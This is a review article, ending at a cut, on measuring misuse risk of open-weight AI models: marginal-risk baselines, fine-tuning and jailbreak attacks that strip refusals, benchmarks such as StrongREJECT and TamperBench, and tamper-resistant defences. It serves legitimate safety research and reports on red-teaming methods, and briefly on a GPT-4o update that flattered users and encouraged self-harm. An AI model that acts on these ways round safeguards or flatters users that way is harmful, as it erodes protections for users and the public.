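# Measuring the Misuse Risk of Open-Weight AI Models: Methods, Results and Gaps

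## Open-weight models and the idea of marginal risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 2, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are examples. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Open weights let a hospital run a model on records that must stay on site and let academics study a model's internals, but they also let a fraudster use a model without anyone monitoring that use.

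The argument over whether to publish model weights dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages from the smallest version to the largest. It did so partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation, but it found no evidence of misuse during the staged release. The argument continues. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying US lawmakers in December 2026 to keep such models available. Researchers can hope to measure one part of the dispute, marginal risk, which is the harm expected with a release minus the harm expected without it.

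### What a downloader gets

A language model answers typed questions by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most models called "open source" come without the training data or the training pipeline. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate term.

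*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can alter them far more freely and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot withdraw access after release and, by default, cannot see how the models are used. Most of these properties bring both benefits and risks. For example, running a model locally protects patient records but also prevents the developer from monitoring its use.

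Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), customer identity checks, and account bans. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without these safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

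Developers also cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had. Restricting who may download the weights is also unreliable. Meta offered its first LLaMA models in 2023 only to researchers who accepted a licence, and the weights leaked almost immediately. Developers therefore have to take precautions before they release the weights. With GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through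 an API followed, and the weights were released last.

Closed models can also be misused. People get past their safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts worded to trick a model into answering), and some developers sell fine-tuning access that customers can use to weaken a model's refusals. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats the difference between open and closed models as one of degree. An API provider can screen requests and add safety examples to a customer's training data, but those countermeasures do not work reliably on weights stored on someone else's computer.

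Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The user starts with the published weights and supplies examples of the behaviour they want, and the training program shifts the weights towards that behaviour. A law firm might use contracts, and speakers of a small language might use texts in that language. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train the Llama 2 series cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Anyone who fine-tunes a Llama 2 model avoids that cost. Fine-tuning is the most common form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer).

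Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning that developers do before release. After its initial training, a model will continue a request for help with a crime much as it continues a request for a recipe. Developers therefore train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it usually refuses such requests. Most of the underlying knowledge stays in the weights, though, and more fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and in which even harmless, commonly used training data accidentally weakened it. Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning intended to remove refusals, raise dangerous capability, or both. One skilled person may be enough to supply a whole community of unskilled users, by uploading the altered model for them to download.

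### A difference between two worlds

Marginal risk compares two worlds that differ in one respect. In one the developer publishes the weights, and in the other it doesn't. Writing $H$ for the harm done over some period,

$$\text{marginal risk} = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{no release}].$$

The baseline is everything a misuser could already use without the release, including web search, textbooks, older open models and closed models. Marginal risk is the harm the release adds beyond that baseline, while absolute risk is the total harm to expect from the model's capabilities, whatever else is available. Absolute risk can be high even when marginal risk is low. For example, an open model may give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but if the same information is already on the web, the release adds little risk.

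*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how an analyst might calculate marginal risk in two steps. The analyst first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the risk in a scenario without a language model. The analyst then adds the model to the same scenario, estimates the risk again and calculates the difference.

Researchers can't observe the effects of releasing a model's weights before it happens, or what would have happened without the release once the weights are out. Every measurement of marginal risk therefore relies on a substitute for the missing case, and much of the disagreement is about whether that substitute is adequate.

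### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system and how. They want analysts to complete six steps separately for each kind of misuse.

1. Identify the threat. This means naming the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different means.
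2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing abuse material).
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. If a model repeats what is on Wikipedia, or writes phishing emails that existing filters catch anyway, it adds little. If it does something new, or produces more than the defenders can process, it may add a lot.
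5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk, since defences adapt and open models can help build them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had free tools, defenders could use the same models on their own code, and it was unclear whether the provider of a closed model could tell a malicious request to find bugs from a legitimate one. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models could be fine-tuned on a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop, and had already been used to cause documented harm. The judgement on vulnerabilities applies to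 the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such judgements to change as capabilities and defences changed.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, against the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed all six. Four of the seven offered nothing on the fourth step, which bears directly on marginal risk. A 2023 study of pandemic pathogens by Gopal and colleagues described its threat clearly but did not compare what a model provides with what a person could find on the internet. Musser's study of disinformation found that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of spreading it (running accounts, evading moderation), which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. Hazell's study of targeted phishing did not examine whether the emails would get past mail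 services' existing protections.

Kapoor and colleagues called these studies incomplete, not wrong. A study with no baseline does not show whether marginal risk is high or low, although people have quoted this survey as if it had settled the matter in favour of release. The framework's designers also acknowledge that it cannot weigh risk against the benefits of openness or deal with kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

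### What official bodies have concluded

The NTIA report, published in July 2024 after an executive order from President Biden and 332 public comments, adopted a strict form of the marginal approach. It counted a risk only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. On that test, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring instead, but acknowledged that evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after somebody has built or released a model with the capability in question.

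That conclusion is now out of date. NTIA also wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By early 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a scientific assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reported that testing of several companies' models could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies therefore released those models in 2025 with extra safeguards, which they were able to keep under their control.

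Later documents offer more on how to test for risk than on how large it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning, and that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. A United Nations scientific panel has called for shared risk thresholds, but Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet set any specifically for open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that both NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear procedure exists for deciding when to use it. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with a baseline, the same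 gap that the 2024 survey found.

### One model, three margins

An example with invented numbers shows how much marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each a step in a dangerous activity, and a new open-weight model with its refusals removed lets a user complete 60. The same user completes 30 with web search alone and 54 with the best earlier open model. A leading closed model could help the user complete 80, but its safeguards block 60 of those, leaving 20.

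| Baseline | Tasks completed | Margin of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 30 | +30 |
| Best earlier open model | 54 | +6 |
| Closed model with safeguards | 20 | +40 |

The new model is the same in every row. A critic of the release will cite 40 and its developer will cite 6, and both figures are arithmetically correct. The closed-model row is also the least stable. If a good jailbreak recovers 45 of the 60 blocked tasks, the closed model's total rises to 65 and the new model's margin falls to −5.

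A real misuser without the new model has all three alternatives and will presumably use the best of them, so the right row is the one for the best alternative. On these numbers, with no jailbreak, that is the earlier open model, and the margin is 6. The strict NTIA test gives the same answer, because a risk that must exceed every baseline can be no larger than the smallest margin. But this assumes that the misuser knows about the best alternative, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from combining tools. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the same assumptions in company safety policies. It finds the assumptions about knowledge and switching questionable and the assumption about combining tools unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can do more together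 than separately.

A difference in scores also does not necessarily mean a difference in harm, because six extra tasks may be trivial or may be the ones at which every previous attempt failed.

### Small steps and a moving baseline

The earlier open model in the example had a baseline too. Imagine a series of releases that score 36, 42, 48, 54 and 60, starting from web search at 30. Each adds 6 to the one before. A developer whose rule is to release anything that adds less than 10 points to what is already available approves all five, and together they have doubled what a misuser can do. With $S_0$ for web search and $S_1$ to $S_n$ for the successive models, the small steps add up to the whole distance:

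$$(S_1 - S_0) + (S_2 - S_1) + \dots + (S_n - S_{n-1}) = S_n - S_0.$$

A developer that kept comparing with web search would have stopped at the second release, which stands 12 points above it.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by using the technology of 2023 as a fixed reference point, while a post-AI baseline includes the released models that enable the most risk. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. One concern is that under a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large overall increase.

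Some companies use a moving baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework included currently available open-weight models in the comparison. An open release can therefore loosen the standard for closed models too. Other industries also judge new systems against existing ones. European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. The difference, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), is that mature industries make such judgements against a stable baseline.

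The moving baseline seems correct for measuring what a single release adds, but it fails as a rule for a whole industry. Withholding the fifth model does not bring back the first four, so the decision about the fifth makes a difference of 6 points. But each release is permanent and becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

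The usual reply is to track absolute risk as well. People turned to marginal risk because this is hard to do: catastrophes are rare, so there is little data from which to estimate their probability. An easier, partial remedy is to report every result against two baselines, one moving and one fixed. The fixed comparison does not measure absolute risk, but it would at least show the 30-point total that is missed when five reports each show 6 points.

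### From release to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as mapping the causal path to a harm and then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. For the misuse of an open-weight model, that path has six links, all of which must hold. The model must (1) have the necessary capability, and someone must (2) remove any safeguards that stand in the way. The misuser must (3) be able to afford to run or alter the model, (4) have the skill to turn its answers into results, and (5) intend the harm and try to cause it. Finally, (6) the defences, from software patches to controls on laboratory materials, must fail.

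The links behave roughly like factors in a product, so a large change in one has little effect when another is close to zero. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, NTIA noted that information may not be the highest barrier, because physically producing the agent still takes equipment and expertise. The factors also affect each other, however. A more capable model can make up for some missing skill, and an easier task may attract more people. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors, although smaller models don't have this barrier.

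Different kinds of study measure different parts of this chain. Experiments that remove a model's refusals test the safeguard link, and usually record what the removal cost. Tests of tamper-resistant safeguards examine the same link by measuring how much effort an attacker needs to defeat them. Worst-case training before release, which OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, measures how capable a model is after someone removes its safeguards and trains it for harm. Benchmark comparisons between open and closed models also measure capability, but against a baseline. They yield the capability lag, which is the time an open model takes to match a closed one.

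Testing human skill requires uplift trials, which give some participants access to a model and others only a baseline such as web search, then compare what the two groups achieve. Intent cannot be measured in a laboratory, so the main evidence on it comes from observing real use through incident reports, criminal forums and altered models on hosting sites. These observations also reflect costs and working defences, though they miss whatever happens on private machines. Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models cover all the links at once, but they rely on judgement for whatever nobody has measured.

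## Experiments that remove a model's safeguards

Removing a model's safeguards is the easiest step between its release and harm to test in a laboratory. A researcher takes an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests, alters it as a misuser might, and measures how often the altered model complies. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could stop GPT-3.5, a closed model that customers could pay to fine-tune, from refusing harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues did much the same to the largest Llama 2 chat model that year, also at little expense.

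Few researchers now doubt that tampering can remove an open-weight model's refusals. It is harder to determine what a tampering experiment must measure for its result to help in assessing misuse risk.

### How such an experiment is built

These experiments start with a threat model, which specifies who is tampering with the model and what they can access. For open weights, the natural choice is an attacker with full access to the weights and activations. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, also includes accidental tampering by developers who adapt a model for a harmless purpose.

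Experiments also differ in the type of tampering they use. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while LoRA, which takes less compute, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Other types of tampering delete some of the weights (pruning), store them less precisely (quantisation), blend two models together, or leave the weights unchanged and perturb the activations while the model runs. Casper and colleagues point out that research on tamper resistance has mostly focused on fine-tuning, and that safeguards that withstand one type of tampering can fail against another. An experiment's results therefore apply only to the types of tampering it tested.

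The attacker's resources are harder to specify, because researchers measure them variously in training steps, examples, computing time and effort. The choice of unit affects how strong a safeguard seems. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training examples could be the larger obstacle, though they think it is unclear how large.

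The number of attempts belongs in the budget too. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and tries are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^K,$$

so an attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 90 tries with a probability of about 60%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model in their original wording. With one try each, a strict scoring method found no harmful answers. With 100 tries each, it found at least one for half of the requests. Some of those are probably scoring errors, since picking the best of 100 answers also picks out the scorer's mistakes.

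Finally, the researcher has to try a range of fine-tuning settings, such as how far each step moves the weights and how long training lasts. A poor choice either leaves the refusals in place or ruins the model, so one failed run is weak evidence that a model is robust. A determined attacker would try other settings, so the researcher has to do the same and report the best result. That result is still only a lower bound on what a better search might achieve.

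### Why tamper at all

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that evaluators should tamper even with closed models, for which simpler tests with prompts may seem sufficient. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the worst behaviour that prompting uncovers is a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They borrow a principle from engineering, where buildings must withstand several times their expected load.

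To test whether the principle holds for language models, they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (weights). They trained 64 versions of it with eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to erase particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. They added a version that another group had published, then ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each of the 65. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice proxy benchmark for hazardous biological knowledge.

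On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the score as the best prompt attack. Testing with prompts alone can make unlearning look more effective than it is. One unlearning method cut a model's score from 70% to 24%, roughly what guessing would get. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 38%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 71%, so the method had apparently removed none of the knowledge.

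Che and colleagues also tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results also modestly improved predictions of a model's worst performance against prompt attacks. With four predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when some were tampering attacks.

All 65 models descend from one original, so this is closer to one case studied in depth than to 65 independent cases. For open-weight models, the argument hardly depends on the correlation anyway, because users can tamper with these models themselves. Yet according to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering.

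### Scoring compliance

Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, is an obvious but poor way to score answers. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three small open models and scored the answers in several ways. One jailbreak, which translated each request into a language that is rare in training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but only 2.7% of the time by criteria that also consider whether the answer is useful. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 were the request translated back into English.

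Those stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 requests that the major developers' models refuse, in six categories that include violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Another language model grades each answer. It decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

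$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is entirely vague and unconvincing. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. A model's overall score is its average across the requests.

Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT against five paid human raters, who together labeled 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT.

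The score does not estimate marginal risk over web search. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, partly so that publishing the answers would create no hazard. A model that scores 0.9 has lost its refusals, but the user could have found the same information with a search engine.

The other weakness is that a convincing answer may still be wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, replaced the rating for convincingness with one for correctness. Its scale runs from instructions that would almost certainly fail to ones that would almost certainly work. Correctness seems the better measure for technical subjects, although only a grader that knows the subject can judge it.

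### Compliance without competence

Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable. Souly and colleagues first noticed this with jailbreaks. They applied 37 of them to a model that already didn't refuse requests, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from lost ability. They also used the same jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o harmless exam questions. In both tests, jailbreaks that were better at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

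Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and the damage stays in the weights. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues searched for the highest StrongREJECT score without considering anything else. The highest-scoring version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question.

A model that lost its capabilities when its safeguards were removed is poor evidence of risk, because harm requires a capable model as well as a missing safeguard. Someone who asks it for working malware will probably get fluent nonsense. Weak models that never refuse were already available to download, so the new release adds nothing for someone who wants one.

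Hossain and colleagues deal with this by limiting how much ability a tampered model can lose. They discard any tampered version whose MMLU-Pro score has dropped by more than 10% of its value before the attack, and report the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. If a model scored 50% on MMLU-Pro before the attack, for example, they would discard any version that scored below 45%.

| Version | StrongREJECT | MMLU-Pro | Relative drop | Within the cap? |
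|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 50% | – | – |
| A | 0.58 | 49% | 2% | yes |
| B | 0.80 | 46% | 8% | yes |
| C | 0.86 | 43% | 14% | no |
| D | 0.94 | 20% | 60% | no |

Version D is the most compliant, so without a cap the result would be its score of 0.94. The cap lowers the result to 0.80, the score of version B. There is a strong case for excluding D, because it has lost most of what made the model worth misusing. The case for excluding C is weaker, because it is only slightly less able than B and is slightly more compliant. With a cap of 20%, C would have qualified and ranked first.

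The cap could also hide a real danger. A capped score fits an attacker who wants a good all-round assistant that never refuses. That is a reasonable default, but MMLU-Pro averages over 14 subjects, from biology to philosophy, and an attacker who needs one narrow skill might accept losses in unrelated subjects that the cap rules out.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues applied this design to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

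Each model faced nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text to imitate accidental tampering. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples: full fine-tuning, LoRA, a multilingual variant, and three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the training examples. The last disturbs the model's internal representations as it runs, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a program ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. These trials produced about 6,700 tampered models in total.

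All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case score above 0.74 when the ability cap was in force. The worst-case score is a model's highest StrongREJECT score under any of the nine attacks. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

The choice of harmful fine-tuning attack made little difference. One form of jailbreak-tuning scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and ordinary LoRA 0.81, so an attacker loses little by using the plainest method. Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised the scores, but by less. The attack on internal representations seemed fairly mild against the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. However, it was the only attack that Hossain and colleagues did not tune, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. It might have done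 better with 40 tuning trials of its own.

The search takes the best of 40 noisy scores, which always inflates these figures a little. But Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate a score to within 0.05 in the worst case, with 90% confidence, so luck can account for only a small part of scores this high.

Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on larger models, with 30 trials each. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. After jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. These tests covered only two larger models and two attacks, but they don't suggest that larger models are more resistant.

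### The opposite effects of post-training

Developers usually publish both a base model, which has had only its initial training, and a post-trained model, which has also been trained to act as an assistant and, normally, to refuse harmful requests. The post-trained models were slightly harder to corrupt than the base models in the Qwen3 family, but easier in the Llama 3 family. The figures below are average StrongREJECT scores after malicious attacks, graded by a small model that Souly and colleagues trained for the purpose.

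| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

The components of the score explain most of this. After tampering, the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama both refused 10% of the time, but the post-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Post-training had made it better at following instructions, and this carried over to harmful ones. Post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused slightly more often than its base model (15% against 9%), and its harmful answers were slightly lower in quality.

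The same breakdown shows that, after malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B refused about as often as that of Qwen3-8B but gave worse answers. Its lower average score (0.76 against 0.84, as graded by a larger general-purpose model) therefore doesn't show that it was more resistant. The StrongREJECT score partly reflects competence because it includes ratings for specificity and convincingness. A low score can mean either that a safeguard held or that the model wasn't capable of a good answer, and only the separate ratings can distinguish the two.

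### Models that carry defences

Four of the five ready-made defended models did about as badly as the undefended one. The fifth used CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful requests in a way that should prevent detailed answers. CRL helped somewhat against fine-tuning on harmless text, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average under malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

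The exception was TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, and after tampering the model still refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But this partial defence made the model much less capable even before any attack. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%.

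Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On both post-trained models, four of the defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, which is worse than guessing, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT after malicious attacks. It is unclear what that 0.70 means, because the cap is relative to the model before the attack. If that model is already broken, the cap doesn't guarantee that the tampered version can do anything.

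Rebuilding other people's defences is also an imperfect way to test them. The researchers found no protective effect from RSN-Tune, one of the seven defences, in either their own version or the original code. CTRL's damage to the Llama model also appeared when they trained on the same data without the defence, which suggests that the training set-up caused the damage rather than the idea behind CTRL.

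Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to at most 64 training steps with only 2% harmful data and tuned the defences against it. Booster then lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, no version of either defence they tuned got below 0.82. The weak attack resembles someone hiding a few harmful examples in the data they send to a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers. Someone with the weights on their own machine has no reason to limit the training or the harmful data, so the strong attack is the relevant one for open-weight models. The next section examines whether more recent defences do better.

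### Small models and indirect measures

TamperBench provides good evidence that tampering can remove refusals in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and fair evidence for models of up to 70 billion. The largest open-weight models are bigger than this, and the obstacle to tampering with them is likely to be the cost and skill that fine-tuning requires. TamperBench does not measure this obstacle because it assumes the attacker already has the money and skill needed.

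It also relies mainly on one measure of harm, StrongREJECT. To check that measure, Hossain and colleagues compared changes in StrongREJECT scores with changes in three other safety benchmarks across 48 pairings of a model with an attack. The rank correlations were moderate, at 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54. They support the broad finding that tampering makes models more harmful, but not comparisons between models whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

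The choice of grader also affects the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks with the larger grading model and 0.76 with the smaller one, even though the smaller one was trained on ratings that used the same written criteria. A threshold such as 0.74 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which grader was used.

There is a more serious doubt about MMLU-Pro, the measure of ability. When a tampered model's MMLU-Pro score dropped by at least 10%, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions dropped by as much in 79 to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro showed no correlation with changes in LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills. A tampered model can therefore lose its biology skills while staying within the cap, and presumably can also keep them while exceeding it. StrongREJECT's six categories also leave out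 biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so both benchmarks are indirect measures of the misuse that worries governments most. The only comparison benchmark that deals specifically with those attacks had a correlation of 0.66.

Sampling noise also affects which versions fall within the cap. The researchers used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For a model that starts at 45%, the cap is 4.5 points below that score. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the noise, but a few versions near the cap may have been misclassified by chance.

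### Safeguards as released

Few developers report running experiments like these on their own models. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, and knew of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. Outsiders have mostly measured the safeguards of leading open-weight models without altering the weights.

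In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the evaluators ran the DeepSeek weights themselves instead of using the company's service, so the result reflects the model without any filters DeepSeek might add.

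The American group included gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model. Its refusals held up far better against a jailbreak than DeepSeek's did, but that does not show that they would hold up against fine-tuning, and the results from TamperBench suggest that they would not. The gap between 94% and 8% is best read as a difference in the effort misuse requires. An existing jailbreak prompt was enough for DeepSeek's model, while someone misusing a more jailbreak-resistant open-weight model would have to fine-tune it or find a copy that somebody else had already altered and uploaded.

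Some models can be misused with even less effort. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and described its safeguards as mixed. They allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American reference models did, but GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI tested the safeguards only against prompts, so the results don't cover tampering. CAISI and its British counterpart also evaluated Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found that its safeguards likewise allowed help with exploits.

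GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Those refusals are reassuring about the safeguard, but they prevent a full comparison of the two models' cyber capabilities. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures will underrate a capable model and understate how much it would help a misuser who jailbroke it.

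A low rate of compliance with direct requests reveals little by itself. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the testers tried to bypass its safeguards.

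## Testing safeguards designed to survive tampering

Ordinary refusal training is so easy to remove that researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to defeat, mostly through two approaches. Tamper-resistant training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model but trains it to keep refusing after someone alters its weights. Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, instead of only breaking a refusal safeguard to reach knowledge it already has.

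Neither approach can prevent tampering permanently. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make tampering difficult. Published estimates of the effort required differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, the one defence that made a noticeable difference in TamperBench, rehearses attacks during training. After each simulated attack, the training program measures how far the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the objective that Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give for TAR is

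$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

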